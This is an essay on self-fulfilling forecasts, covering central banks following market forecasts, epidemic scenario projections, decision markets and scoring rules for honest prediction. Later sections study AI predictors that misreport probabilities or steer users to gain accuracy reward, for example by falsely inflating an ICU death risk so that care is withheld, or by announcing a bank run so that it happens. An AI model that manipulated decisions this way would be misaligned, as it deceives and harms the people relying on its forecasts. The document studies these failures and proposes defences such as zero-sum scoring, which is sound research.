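Woodford (1994), in *Nonstandard Indicators for Monetary Policy*, used essentially the same model to ask which k the bank would choose once it knew how traders made their forecasts. If traders expect a k of 1, their forecast contains half of the shock, so a bank that wants to cancel the whole shock should double the forecast by using a k of 2. If they expect a k of 2, their forecast contains a third of the shock, and the bank should use a k of 3. The best k is always one more than the k that traders expect, so no k can be both what traders expect and the best choice for the bank.

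The 1954 theorem requires a continuous reaction and a bounded range. The reaction here is continuous, but k can rise without limit, so the theorem does not apply.

Woodford noted that the bank could still make inflation very stable by choosing a very large k, but he disliked this option because it would give the forecaster "extreme power over the economy". In this model, with a k of 99, a forecaster who overstated inflation by one point would make the bank lower it by 99 points.

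The problem disappears if the bank can observe the shock directly. It then sets i equal to u, and traders correctly forecast that inflation will be on target. Their forecast contains no information about the shock, but the bank doesn't need that information from them.

Woodford also used the model to warn against judging an indicator by how well it has predicted inflation. Supporters of the new indicators, such as commodity prices and gaps between interest rates, usually argued that these had predicted inflation well. But an indicator with a good record may stop predicting inflation once the bank starts to follow it. And if a bank already responds to an indicator in the best possible way, the indicator no longer predicts inflation at all, so a statistician might wrongly advise the bank to ignore it.

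It therefore matters why an indicator works. Figures on oil production would reveal a shortage whatever the bank planned to do. A bond yield that depends on expected inflation reveals the shortage only if traders think the bank will let inflation rise. Supporters had regarded sensitivity to expectations as an advantage, but Woodford argued that it was a disadvantage.

### Too few equilibria and too many

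Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, examined the problem in a fuller model of the economy, with prices that adjust slowly and shocks to both demand and supply. In a rational expectations equilibrium, people make the best forecasts they can from what they know, including what they know about the bank's rule. Bernanke and Woodford found that strict targeting, which keeps private forecasts of inflation exactly on target, usually has no such equilibrium. They also found that policies close to strict targeting are likely to have undesirable effects. One reason may be that, in the small model, a bank needs a very large k to get close to strict targeting.

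Their other main result is that, within a wider class of forecast-based rules, a single rule often has many equilibria, so the same economy under the same rule could end up with quite different levels of inflation.

Woodford's earlier paper shows how this can happen. In one example, short-term interest rates rise above longer-term ones when people need more money, so the bank creates money whenever it sees such a gap. Suppose people expect prices to rise quickly at first and then more slowly. This expectation also pushes short-term rates above longer-term ones. The bank takes the gap as a sign that people need more money and creates it, and prices rise as expected.

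In Woodford's numerical illustration, expectations can fulfil themselves only if the bank expands the money supply by more than 4% for each point of the gap. If it expands the supply by 10%, prices can climb to a permanently higher level without any shock to the economy. So a strong reaction can leave the bank with no equilibrium if it pushes against the forecast, or more than one if it pushes in the same direction.

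Bernanke and Woodford concluded that private forecasts may contain useful information, but that a central bank must base its decisions on an explicit model of the economy. Woolsey (2011), in *Bernanke and Woodford on Targeting the Forecast*, quotes passages from their paper that are more favorable to private forecasts than this conclusion suggests. They thought it desirable for a bank's policy to keep private forecasts on target, as long as the bank did not choose the policy by reacting to those forecasts. They also thought the bank could ask private forecasters how large the shocks were and put the answers into its own model.

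That amounts to asking traders for u instead of m. In the model, the size of an oil shortage does not depend on interest rates, so their answer stays true however strongly the bank reacts to it.

Woolsey, an economist who favours using markets in monetary policy, objected that Bernanke and Woodford had assumed that all forecasters knew the one true model of the economy. If they did, the bank could simply hire one of them. But forecasters disagree, and nobody has all the relevant information. A market is attractive because it might combine what they know.

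### Fixing the price and counting the trades

The best-known attempt to let a central bank follow market forecasts without circularity comes from the economist Scott Sumner. He wants central banks to stabilise the growth of nominal GDP, the value of everything a country produces, measured in current prices. In a 2009 debate on the website Cato Unbound, he recalled suggesting in 1995 that the Fed could use the price of a nominal GDP futures contract as a guide. He accepted that Bernanke and Woodford had found a problem with this, but pointed out that they had also suggested an alternative, using the market to predict which policy would hit the target instead of what would happen.

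Under Sumner's plan, the Fed fixes the price of the contract and buys or sells as many as traders want. A reader's comment on *NGDP futures targeting* (2016), a post on Sumner's blog The Money Illusion, quotes a version with a growth target of 3.65%, in which the contract costs $1.0365. Traders who expect faster growth buy it, and those who expect slower growth sell it. For every $1 of contracts that traders buy, the Fed sells $1,000 of bonds, which takes money out of the economy, and for every $1 they sell, it buys $1,000 of bonds, which puts money in.

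The price is fixed, so nobody can learn anything from it, but the trades together record what people think. Suppose traders expect growth of only 2% with the current money supply. They sell contracts, and each sale adds money and raises expected growth, until it reaches 3.65% and they stop. The expected miss is then zero, as under strict targeting, but the bank has already made the whole correction because its move depends on the total trades and not on the remaining miss.

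### Why anyone would trade

A trader's profit depends on growth missing the target, and the trades help prevent that. Woolsey (2013) argued in *Index Futures Targeting the Circularity Problem* that the circularity therefore returns in a weaker form. Traders who know that their trades will bring growth back to target have no reason to trade, but if the bank cannot change the money supply until they do, growth misses the target.

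Woolsey thought that trading would stop early rather than never start. Suppose the target is 5%, traders expect 4%, and they need an expected gain of at least 0.3 points to cover their costs and risk. They will sell contracts until expected growth reaches 4.7% and then stop. Everyone, including the bank, will know that growth will be too low, but nobody will have an incentive to close the gap. Sumner's remedy was to subsidise the market, for example by paying generous interest on the deposits traders must put down.

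Disagreement among traders also helps. If some expect growth of 7% and others 3%, both groups can trade at the same time and expect to profit. However, people who expect growth close to the target don't trade, so the bank's policy balances the more extreme opinions.

Sumner also proposed a contingent auction, which avoids waiting for trades. Before the Fed sets an interest rate, traders state how many contracts they would buy or sell at each possible rate. They might offer to buy 900 and sell 300 if the rate is 2%, buy 600 and sell 600 if it is 3%, and buy 200 and sell 1,000 if it is 4%. The Fed would choose 3%, where the offers balance. Each offer already assumes a particular rate, so the Fed's reaction cannot make it out of date.

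Sumner said that Robin Hanson, an expert on prediction markets, thought this design made more sense. Sumner still preferred the original plan, because the auction requires the Fed to choose a policy instrument in advance. If it chose interest rates, there might be no rate of zero or above at which the offers balanced. The auction also gives traders little reward for information they all share. If they agree about the economy, they have nothing to trade at the rate the Fed chooses, and so earn nothing for revealing what they know.

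Woolsey's own version gives the bank more freedom. The bank can change policy whenever it likes, but has to buy and sell the contract at the target price. If nobody trades, the bank sets policy as it would without the market. If traders sell heavily, a cautious bank loosens its policy until buyers and sellers balance, while a more confident one keeps its policy and bets against them.

Some circularity remains here. If there were only one trader, and the bank always adjusted its policy until that trader wanted to withdraw the bet, the trader would never gain by betting. But the bank could still act on its own forecast, so growth need not miss the target. This is a reasonable answer to the circularity problem, although it accepts much of what Bernanke and Woodford said. The bank still needs its own view of the economy, and the market only supplements it.

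### Hamilton's and Smith's objections

In Cato Unbound's *There Are Limits to What Monetary Policy Can Accomplish*, the economist James Hamilton doubted that the Fed could learn anything from the number of trades. In an ordinary market, the information is in the price. If traders all had the same information and did not mind risk, they would want to buy or sell without limit at any price except the one they thought correct, at which they would not want to trade at all. In a more realistic market, the number of trades also depends on how much traders disagree, how cautious they are and how much they can borrow.

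In *From Discretion to Futures Targeting, One Step at a Time* (Cato Unbound), Sumner replied that demand would not be unlimited, because every trade changes the money supply and therefore the growth that traders expect. This answers the first half of Hamilton's objection but not the second. A cautious group of traders might stop selling while growth was still well below the target, and the Fed could not tell this from a market in which everyone was satisfied.

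Hamilton also said that no market could make the Fed hit a target it did not control. If the Fed took bets on the orbit of Mars and adjusted the money supply in response, Mars would not move. Sumner answered that a central bank that can create money and buy any asset can always raise spending eventually, and that he had meant expected growth over the next 12 months, not growth in a single quarter. Hamilton's objection is fair for short horizons, but it applies to any target the Fed might set and has nothing to do with circularity.

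The economics writer Noah Smith objected instead that markets become accurate because people who spot a wrong price can profit by correcting it, and Sumner's plan fixes the price. Sumner replied on The Money Illusion that the plan was never meant to discover a price. He compared it with the gold standard, under which governments fixed the price of gold and the quantity of money adjusted.

The comparison explains the plan but does not show that the quantity would be right. That depends on well-informed people trading, and Sumner expects so little trading that he would count a quiet market as a success. In a quiet market, one trader could greatly change the money supply. At $1,000 of bonds for each $1 of contracts, someone who sold $1 million of contracts would add $1 billion to it unless others took the opposite side. Sumner was not worried about manipulation, and other traders would have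 an incentive to bet against it. But a manipulator with much more money at stake in the bond market might accept the loss, as the fund that bought Venezuelan bonds was prepared to do.

By 2016, Sumner was defending the plan mainly as a way to discipline the Fed. He thought the Fed had known how to prevent the collapse in spending in 2008–09 but had been too timid, and that it would have acted if it had faced huge losses on bets against the market. The prospect of such losses can discipline a central bank even if the market provides no new information, so the circularity problem weakens this argument much less than it weakens the original one.

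### Traders who watch the bank

A central bank can lose information from markets even if it follows no rule. Morris and Shin (2005), in *Central Bank Transparency and the Signal Value of Prices*, described how central banks' efforts to shape expectations, by publishing targets and forecasts, conflict with their efforts to learn from them. The more a bank persuades traders to share its view, the more it sees only "its own reflection" in market prices.

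Morris and Shin's evidence includes a study by Levin, Natalucci and Piger of inflation forecasts six to ten years ahead. In five countries whose central banks had announced inflation targets (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Sweden and the United Kingdom), these forecasts no longer moved with actual inflation. In the United States and the euro area, they still did. Central bankers call such steady forecasts "well anchored" and regard them as an achievement, since people who expect low inflation are less likely to cause high inflation. Morris and Shin argue that these forecasts are also uninformative, because a forecast that stays at 2% whatever happens gives the bank no warning that inflation is about to rise.

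Traders also pay more attention to any number they think the bank is watching. In October 1979, the Fed began to put more emphasis on the growth of the money supply, which it already reported every week. In the hour and a half around each report, the variance of changes in a short-term interest rate was more than thirty times as large over the next three years as over the previous two. The reports had changed little, but traders now expected the Fed, and one another, to react to them.

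### Prediction markets at the Federal Reserve

Central banks now have many more market forecasts available. Kalshi runs markets on the words executives will say, and also on inflation, unemployment, economic growth and the Fed's decisions. A Fed working paper, *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026), tested how accurate these markets have been.

On the day before each Fed meeting since 2022, the interest rate that Kalshi traders considered most likely was always the one the Fed chose. Older futures contracts on the same rate did slightly worse, mainly because of the September 2024 meeting, when the Fed cut rates by half a point and many people had expected a quarter. About 150 days before a meeting, Kalshi was about as accurate as the New York Fed's survey of professionals. Kalshi's median forecast of the main monthly inflation figure missed by 0.063 percentage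 points on average, compared with 0.081 for a Bloomberg survey, and its unemployment forecasts were about as accurate as the survey's.

These results don't show that the Fed could safely follow the markets, because none of the forecasts was part of a rule for setting policy. The inflation forecasts were for a month that had already ended but whose figures had not yet been released. The Fed could not change that month's prices, so R was flat and circularity could not arise. Circularity would arise for forecasts of inflation a year or more ahead, which interest rates can affect.

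Markets on the Fed's decisions have the opposite problem, because more than one forecast could be self-consistent. If the Fed always did what traders thought most likely, either a forecast of a rate cut or a forecast of no change would come true. Bernanke warned in 2004 that a policy of meeting traders' expectations "quickly degenerates into a hall of mirrors". Kalshi's perfect record on the eve of meetings doesn't show, on its own, whether the Fed explains its plans well or dislikes surprising investors. Traders certainly listen to the Fed. The market's probability of a cut in July 2025 rose to 25% after remarks by two Fed governors, then fell after a strong jobs report.

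Diercks and his colleagues recommend the markets as a supplement to the Fed's other information. They suggest that the Fed use the markets to check whether investors have understood its statements and to see how uncertain people are. Bernanke had recommended market forecasts of interest rates for the first purpose. Neither use requires the Fed to change its policy whenever a forecast moves, so neither creates the circularity that Bernanke and Woodford described.

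No central bank appears to set policy mechanically by private or market forecasts. The nearest case in Woodford's 1994 paper is the Fed of the 1980s. According to the economist Marvin Goodfriend, it tended to raise short-term interest rates when long-term rates rose. Several central banks practise inflation-forecast targeting, but they use their own forecasts. In *The Case for Forecast Targeting as a Monetary Policy Strategy*, Woodford (2007) names the Bank of England and the central banks of Sweden, Norway and New Zealand, all of which base their projections on how they intend to set interest rates.

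## The epidemic projection that gives one outcome for each response

In Sumner's contingent auction, traders make offers for each possible interest rate before the central bank chooses one. Epidemic modellers have done something similar. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, a group of academic teams and government agencies formed in December 2020, published separate projections for several sets of assumptions, such as high and low vaccination, rather than a single forecast of the epidemic.

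*Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) describes how the Hub produced its projections. In nearly every round, the organisers chose two uncertain factors, set two levels for each, and asked modelling teams for projections under all four combinations. Early rounds varied vaccination and restrictions on contact, and later ones varied the properties of new variants. Between four and nine teams projected weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths for the next 12 to 52 weeks, and the Hub combined their results. It released 14 rounds between February 2021 and November 2022.

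### Two projections that can both be right

Suppose a health department restricts gatherings whenever the forecast for a given week is at least 1,000 hospital admissions. There would be 1,200 admissions without the restrictions and 700 with them. By the threshold rule, no single forecast is self-consistent, but a response schedule with two rows is accurate:

| | Admissions | Result of announcing this number as the only forecast |
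|---|---|---|
| Measures taken | 700 | no measures, 1,200 admissions |
| Measures not taken | 1,200 | measures, 700 admissions |

Both rows of the schedule remain true however the department reacts. If it restricts gatherings, there will be 700 admissions, and it will still be true that there would have been 1,200 otherwise. The policymakers who intervene when the announced probability of a bad outcome is above 1/2 can also be given an accurate schedule. As Boeken and colleagues point out, the probability of the bad outcome is 1 if they do nothing and 0 if they intervene.

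This schedule lists an outcome for each action. A forecaster could instead publish the response function R, which gives an outcome for each forecast. In this case, a forecast below 1,000 leads to 1,200 admissions, and a forecast of 1,000 or more leads to 700. To write this second schedule, the forecaster has to understand both the disease and the department's rule. If the department raised its threshold to 1,500, only the schedule over forecasts would become wrong.

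A schedule for a contrarian is useful only if it lists the outcome for each possible forecast. The contrarian's action is the outcome, so a schedule that listed the outcome for each action would contain only rows like "if he turns left, he will turn left".

### How the Hub's projections turned out

A projection can be wrong because of its assumptions or because of its model. If a team assumes that 80% of people will be vaccinated and only 60% are, it may project too few deaths even with a perfect model. Howerton and colleagues therefore checked the assumptions first, and tested the models only where the assumptions had been reasonable.

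The organisers usually chose the two levels of each factor so that the true value would fall between them, such as 70% and 80% vaccination. Of the 28 factors in the published rounds, 19 could be compared with later data, and for 14 of these the true value fell between the two levels. New variants were a bigger problem. In 7 of the 14 published rounds, a variant that no scenario had included became dominant, on average 22 weeks into the projection. Omicron made another round obsolete before the Hub could release it.

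To test the models, Howerton and colleagues dropped the weeks after such a variant took over and kept the scenarios closest to what had happened. This left 31% of the combinations of scenario and week. The ranges in the Hub's combined projections should have contained the true number 95% of the time, but they contained it about 79% of the time, compared with roughly 40% for a typical single model. The combined projections also did much better than assuming that numbers would stay the same, but they projected a rise in only 24% of the periods when numbers were rising.

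The two kinds of error were not fully separated. If the models were good, the most realistic scenarios should have produced the most accurate projections, but this happened in only 24 of 42 comparisons. In the others, some projections were accurate for the wrong reasons.

The evaluation is least informative about the rows that matter most here. Howerton and colleagues couldn't check the assumptions about restrictions, because they didn't find detailed enough data on how far people had complied. They also didn't test whether the *differences* between scenarios were right, which someone choosing between policies needs to know. Officials used the Hub's projections when they decided to recommend new boosters for a wide range of ages from September 2022. After that decision, nobody would see whether the projections that assumed no such recommendation were true, although the decision didn't make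 them false.

Boeken and colleagues call a schedule observationally correct if it gives the right outcomes for actions that could still be taken after its publication, and counterfactually correct if it gives the right outcomes for actions that no longer could be. Ordinary data can test only observational correctness.

### When readers work out which row will come true

The schedule leaves out which action the department will take, and many readers want to know. Faust and Leeper (2005), in *Forecasts and Inflation Reports*, compare a central bank to a bus driver whose passenger asks when they will arrive. The driver replies that the trip takes 48 hours at 60 miles an hour and 40 hours at 80, with a 1% chance of a collision at the higher speed. The passenger can work out the arrival time only by knowing how the driver weighs speed against safety. Faust and Leeper conclude that central banks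 should first publish the interest rates they expect to set, then the inflation and growth they expect to follow, and only then projections for other rates.

The health department's readers can guess more easily. If they know that it acts when the projection without measures is at least 1,000, they can infer that it will act and that admissions will be 700. Some may then feel safe enough to visit friends more often. Suppose there are 700 admissions if the projection with measures is at least 800, because people stay careful, and 900 if it is lower, because they relax. No number in that row is then accurate, since projecting 700 leads to 900 admissions and projecting 900 leads to 700.

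The schedule fails here because announcing it affects admissions in a way its rows leave out. Boeken and colleagues prove that if we know only which factors can influence which others, we can be sure an accurate schedule exists only if the announcement affects the outcome solely through the action listed in the rows and no hidden cause affects both the action and the outcome. An accurate schedule may still exist when these conditions fail. For instance, if people relaxed gradually as the projection fell, the continuity theorem would guarantee an accurate number for the row.

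The forecaster can also split the row in two, with 700 admissions if people stay careful under the measures and 900 if they relax. The Hub combined two factors in this way, although they mostly concerned vaccines and variants. But each extra factor with two levels doubles the number of rows and makes it harder for readers to tell which row applies to them. A projection can also be wrong because people behave in a way that no row covers, even if they are not reacting to the schedule. Howerton and colleagues list people's response to a lull in cases in early summer 2021 among the likely reasons the Hub misjudged the Delta wave.

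Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, gives an example of rows that are too broad. A diner asks for a prediction about each nearby restaurant without saying what they would order. If the prediction is that they won't enjoy one of the restaurants, they may order something cheap there, which would help make the prediction true. A separate prediction for each dish would remove that influence.

### The forecaster who misstates the other row

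The discussion so far assumes an honest forecaster, but one who wants a good score may lie, because only one row of the schedule is ever tested. In 1999 Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which traders forecast the result of each possible action, the decision-maker picks the action with the best forecast, and the market cancels all bets on the other actions. In 2010 Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed that this arrangement can reward traders for lying.

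*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the problem with a company choosing between solar and wind power. A prediction market currently gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a 1/3 chance. The market pays experts for improving on the previous forecast, using a version of the Brier score.

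If the expert tells the truth, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because they have not changed the wind forecast. If the expert corrects the solar forecast but also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and the expert can expect to earn 2/9 for the correction. The company ends up with the worse investment, and since it never builds the wind farm, nobody can show that the expert lied about it.

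Chen and colleagues found that the decision-maker can remove this temptation by choosing at random, with some chance of every action, and dividing each score by the probability of the action it concerns. Suppose the company takes the option that looks better with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. It then multiplies any score for the less likely option by 10. The expert can expect the same total as if the company had tried both. Correcting the solar forecast now adds 2/9, or about 0.22, to the expert's expected score. Lying about wind subtracts 0.32, so an expert who lies can expect a net loss of about 0.10.

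They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect any question they know will never be marked. If any question might be marked, and the ones less likely to be marked carry more weight, students have good reason to answer them all properly.

Chen and colleagues also proved that a decision market cannot reward honesty about every action unless each has some chance, however small, of being chosen. A health department would occasionally have to leave gatherings unrestricted even when it expected this to fill the hospitals. If it did so once in 1,000 decisions, it would have to multiply the score for that row by 1,000, so a forecaster's pay would depend mostly on a few rare events.

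*Beyond Self-Resolution*, a 2026 paper on paying for honest advice, lists several alternatives, including scoring forecasts on something that becomes known before the decision. The paper does not discuss epidemics, but next week's hospital admissions could serve this purpose, since many of the patients are already infected. But a forecaster who predicts next week's admissions well may still be bad at predicting the effect of restrictions.

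Another option is to ask one expert which action to take and pay them according to how well it turns out. The expert then wants the best result too, and the decision-maker never has to take a bad action on purpose. But the decision-maker learns much less. According to *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026), Oesterheld and Conitzer showed in 2020 that when the decision depends on the reports, the only thing an expert can be made to report truthfully is how good they expect the recommended action to be.

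### Two predictors in competition

Hudson proposes a way to get honest predictions without random choices. The paper is about "oracle AI", a system that only answers questions and makes predictions. Some researchers consider such a system safer than one that acts, but its predictions could still influence events.

In Hudson's example, an intensive-care unit can give extra attention to a patient who has a 90% chance of dying without it and a 20% chance with it. A predictor reports a probability of death for each option, and the unit chooses the option with the lower probability. The outcome is easier to predict without the extra care, because 90% is closer to certainty than 20%. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty for an accurate prediction is 0.09 without the care and 0.16 with it. A predictor designed only to minimize this penalty will therefore report an accurate 90% for no extra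 care and a false, higher number, such as 95%, for extra care. The unit then withholds the care, so the false prediction is never tested.

If the unit can say exactly what it values, it could pay the predictor for that as well as for accuracy. Boeken and colleagues show that adding a suitably scaled accuracy score to a payment based on the result can make a predictor both honest and helpful. For example, the unit could pay 1 if the patient survives and subtract the Brier penalty whether or not the patient survives. An accurate predictor would then expect 0.64 if the patient gets extra care and 0.01 otherwise. Survival is easy to measure, but Hudson doubts that people can write down everything they want from a powerful AI system.

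Hudson's solution uses at least two predictors and gives each one its accuracy score minus the average score of the others. If the unit withholds the care, the outcome becomes easier for all of them to predict, so none gains on the others. For each option, the unit considers only the most favourable prediction from any predictor.

Suppose the patient has a 20% chance of dying with extra care, but both predictors report 95%. The unit withholds the care, both predict the outcome equally well, and each scores 0. This shared lie is unstable because either predictor could do better by reporting 20%. The unit would then provide the care, and the honest predictor would beat the other by an expected 0.75², or about 0.56. If a predictor instead understated the risk without extra care enough that the unit withheld the care, it would lose to an honest rival.

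Hudson proves that when every predictor is doing the best it can given what the others say, the decision-maker always takes the best action and gets honest predictions about it. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules like this one can achieve that. Predictors have no reason to lie about the other actions, but no strict reason to be accurate about them either. The decision-maker can give them a reason by choosing at random among several acceptable actions. It never has to risk an action it considers disastrous, as it would in Chen and colleagues' method.

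The proofs assume that all predictors have the same information. Suppose one predictor has no information about the patient and always predicts 50%, for a penalty of 0.25. An accurate predictor beats it by 0.09 if the patient gets extra care and by 0.16 otherwise, so the accurate predictor's lead is again larger when the care is withheld. Two copies of one AI model may have the same information, but two human experts or two rival companies' models usually won't.

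Hudson tested the method on small neural networks in a simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes. Training rewarded the networks for influencing the decision whenever this made their predictions more accurate. Networks trained alone learned to steer the simulated user towards predictable actions. Their predictions became more accurate for the chosen action but less accurate across all actions, and the user's results stopped improving early. With zero-sum training, both accuracy and the user's results kept rising.

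In a second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to manipulate. Zero-sum training with two slightly different predictions from the same network reduced the manipulation faster and further than training in which predictions could not affect the decision. This is encouraging because the theory requires the two predictions to agree exactly, and these did not. But both came from one network, so the experiment provides little evidence about predictors with very different information.

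### Learning the response from past forecasts

An honest forecaster still has to find out which outcome belongs in each row. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) studied when a prediction's effect on its outcome can be learned from past data. They wanted to estimate the expected outcome for a person with known characteristics x if the announced prediction were ŷ, which gives a separate response function R for each kind of person. Their method trains a second model on past cases, with the characteristics and the original prediction as inputs.

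The difficulty is that most predictors always give the same prediction for the same characteristics. Suppose a lender gives each applicant a risk score of 2x, where x measures existing debts, and later finds average losses of 10x. The debts may explain all of the losses, or they may explain only 4x, with each point of the risk score adding 3 because it raises the applicant's interest rate. Both explanations fit the data perfectly, but if the lender changed the score to 3x, losses would stay at 10x under the first and rise to 13x under the second.

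Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which the data can separate the two effects:

- **Some predictions are random.** If the lender adds a little noise to its scores, applicants with the same debts get different scores, and it can compare them. This works only for scores within the range it has tried, and lenders may not be allowed to set interest rates by lot.
- **The prediction formula is more complicated than the direct effect.** If the score includes x² but debts affect losses in a straight line, any curve in the losses must come from the score. The lender has to assume the straight line.
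- **Predictions fall into categories.** The lender can compare applicants just above and just below a cutoff, as Cutter and Neidell did with days around the pollution-alert threshold. To apply the result far from the cutoff, the lender must also assume that the effects of debts and predictions simply add up.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested this using census data on income, with simulated effects of predictions added. When the original predictor was a fixed linear formula, including its predictions as an input made the second model worse at predicting what would happen under a new predictor. In each of the three favourable situations, including them removed almost all of the extra error. Because the effects were simulated to match the theory's assumptions, the experiments show that the method works when those assumptions hold, but not how often they hold for real people.

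The method also requires a record of the predictions, which public datasets rarely include, and it can miss a jump that lies outside the data. A road authority that had only announced delays of less than 30 minutes would have no record of what happens when the extra lane opens. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues advise changing a predictor in small steps, but a step from 29 minutes to 30 would change the outcome completely.

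Randomising the action instead of the prediction can also work, if predictions affect outcomes only through the action. The random choices that Chen and colleagues need for honest scoring would therefore also show forecasters what to put in each row. Lenders and schools, which make thousands of similar decisions, are better placed to learn this way than epidemic modellers. A country has few epidemics to learn from, and the method assumes that one person's reaction to a projection doesn't affect other people's outcomes, whereas in an epidemic it changes their risk of infection. Most of the Hub's teams instead calculated their projections from models of how the disease spreads.

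## The AI forecaster scored on accuracy

The neural networks in Hudson's experiment learned to steer a simulated user towards predictable actions. Every action in that experiment had an accurate prediction, so better training could lead the networks to it. When no forecast can be accurate, a trained predictor still has to announce one, and its forecast depends on how its developers trained it.

Suppose an AI system forecasts each morning whether a factory machine will break down that day. If the announced chance is at least 30%, engineers service the machine, which always prevents a breakdown. If it is lower, they leave the machine alone and it always breaks down. For an announced probability p:

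R(p) = 1 (breakdown) if p < 0.3
R(p) = 0 (no breakdown) if p ≥ 0.3

No probability is self-consistent here, as in the case of the policymakers who intervened above 1/2. The developers measure accuracy by squared error (the Brier score).

### Three ways to train the predictor

The developers could build a predictor that searches for the report with the lowest penalty, allowing for how the engineers will react.

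| Announced chance | What happens | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | breakdown | 1 |
| 0.29 | breakdown | 0.5041 |
| 0.3 | no breakdown | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | no breakdown | 0.25 |
| 1 | no breakdown | 1 |

Below 0.3, the penalty is (1 − p)², which is always more than 0.49. From 0.3 upwards, it is p², which is lowest at 0.3. This score-maximising predictor therefore reports 30% every morning, the engineers service the machine every day, and the machine never breaks down.

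The factory avoids breakdowns only because the threshold happens to be low. If the engineers waited for a forecast of 70%, announcing 70% would prevent the breakdown at a penalty of 0.49, while announcing 69% would allow it at a penalty of only 0.0961. The same predictor would then announce 69%, however much damage a breakdown did, and the machine would break down every day. In general, the best report is at the threshold or just below it, and the breakdown happens if the threshold is above 1/2.

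Researchers call the best-scoring report performatively optimal. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that this report is usually hard to find, because the predictor has to explore how the world responds to every possible forecast.

A simpler predictor learns from each day's result without considering its own effect. After each day, it moves its forecast 1% of the way towards what happened:

new forecast = old forecast + 0.01 × (result − old forecast)

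This is gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, applied to the Brier penalty with the result treated as given. A forecast of 0.3 prevents the breakdown, so the next forecast is 0.297. That one allows a breakdown, which raises the next to about 0.304. Once the forecast is near the threshold, it stays between 0.297 and 0.307. The upward and downward moves must therefore nearly cancel over time, which is possible only if the frequency of breakdowns is close to the average forecast. So the machine breaks down on about 30% of days. (With steps of 10%, the forecasts settle into a three-day cycle of 29.9%, 36.9% and 33.2%, and the machine breaks down every third day.)

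At the other extreme, the developers could refit the predictor to the latest result alone. After a breakdown, it forecasts a 100% chance of another, the engineers service the machine, and nothing goes wrong. It then forecasts 0% and the machine breaks down, so every forecast is as wrong as possible.

| Predictor | Long-run forecasts | Days with a breakdown | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-maximising | 30% | none | 0.09 |
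| Gradual, 1% steps | 29.7% to 30.7% | about 30% | about 0.21 |
| Fully refitted | 0% and 100% in turn | 50% | 1 |

The gradual predictor's average penalty of 0.21 comes from about 0.49 on the 30% of days with a breakdown and about 0.09 on the rest.

Someone who takes the score-maximising predictor literally expects a breakdown on three days in ten and never sees one. The gradual predictor looks better. If the factory rounds its published forecasts to the nearest 5%, readers see 30% every day and breakdowns on about 30% of days, which is nearly perfect calibration. But an engineer who sees the unrounded number knows each morning whether there will be a breakdown. The forecasts that Perdomo's method produces against the rainmaker have the same weakness. Readers of the fully refitted predictor should believe the opposite of what it announces, because they will then be right every day as long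 as the engineers keep taking it literally.

The two standard ways of judging forecasts therefore disagree. The predictor that announces 30% for something that never happens gets a better Brier score than the one under which the machine breaks down three days in ten, but the second is better calibrated, at least on rounded forecasts.

### Why a good score does not require honesty

Predictors can also have a reason to misreport when an accurate forecast is available. Oesterheld and colleagues studied predictors that know R and maximise their expected score under a proper scoring rule. With the Brier score, the expected penalty has two parts:

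(p − R(p))² + R(p) × (1 − R(p))

The first part is the squared error of the forecast. The second measures how unpredictable the event is, from 0 when the outcome is certain to 0.25 when the chance is even. A weather forecaster can't change the second part, so it can improve its score only by forecasting honestly. If the forecast affects the event, the predictor can accept some error to make the event easier to predict.

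Suppose announcing a forecast of p makes the chance of an event 0.2 + p/2. The only self-consistent forecast is 40%. The expected penalty is 0.2 + 0.1p, which is 0.24 for an honest report of 40% and 0.20 for a report of 0. A predictor that minimizes its expected penalty therefore announces that the event is impossible, although the event then has a 20% chance of happening.

The newspaper's forecast of a bank run shows how much harm this could do. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent there, and an honest 10% has an expected penalty of 0.09. By Oesterheld and colleagues' formula, announcing 100% makes the true chance of a run 94.6%, which gives the lowest expected penalty, 0.054. A predictor rewarded only for accuracy would therefore announce 100% and almost certainly cause a run.

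No proper scoring rule prevents this in general. The proof starts from an imaginary world in which the event's probability always matches the forecast. Some forecasts score better than others in that world, because some probabilities are easier to predict. Oesterheld and colleagues then shift the event's probability very slightly towards one chosen forecast, which makes it the only self-consistent one. The scores hardly change, so some other forecast, though now slightly wrong, still scores better. They also show that this is typical, because for a response function picked at random from a broad class of smooth ones, the probability is zero that the best-scoring report is a self-consistent forecast strictly between 0 and 1.

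The report's error depends on the slope of R, which is how much the chance of the event changes as the forecast changes. Under the Brier score, the error is at most half the steepest slope. If raising the forecast by 10 points never changes the true chance by more than 1 point, the report can be off by at most 5 points. Under the logarithmic score, the standard training objective for language models, the limit is about 2.2 points.

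The report can be much further from the self-consistent forecast than from the true chance, because the true chance changes with the report. In the example with a slope of one half, the report of 0 is 20 points from the true chance but 40 points from the self-consistent forecast.

### Better scoring rules and their limits

For a yes-or-no event, developers who know the steepest slope can choose a scoring rule that keeps the report as close to the truth as they like. Oesterheld and colleagues use a rule whose stakes grow exponentially with the forecast, and they prove that every rule with such a guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially. With a slope of 1 and a permitted error of one percentage point, their rule penalizes a small misreport near 2/3 about 17 million times as much as the same misreport near 1/2. A predictor trained this way might learn to be accurate near 2/3 but learn almost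 nothing near 1/2.

The exponential rule also favours the highest self-consistent forecast, which is 90% for the bank run. The developers could instead ask for the chance that the bank will *avoid* a run, and the rule would then favour a safe bank, but the bank's future would depend on how they worded the question.

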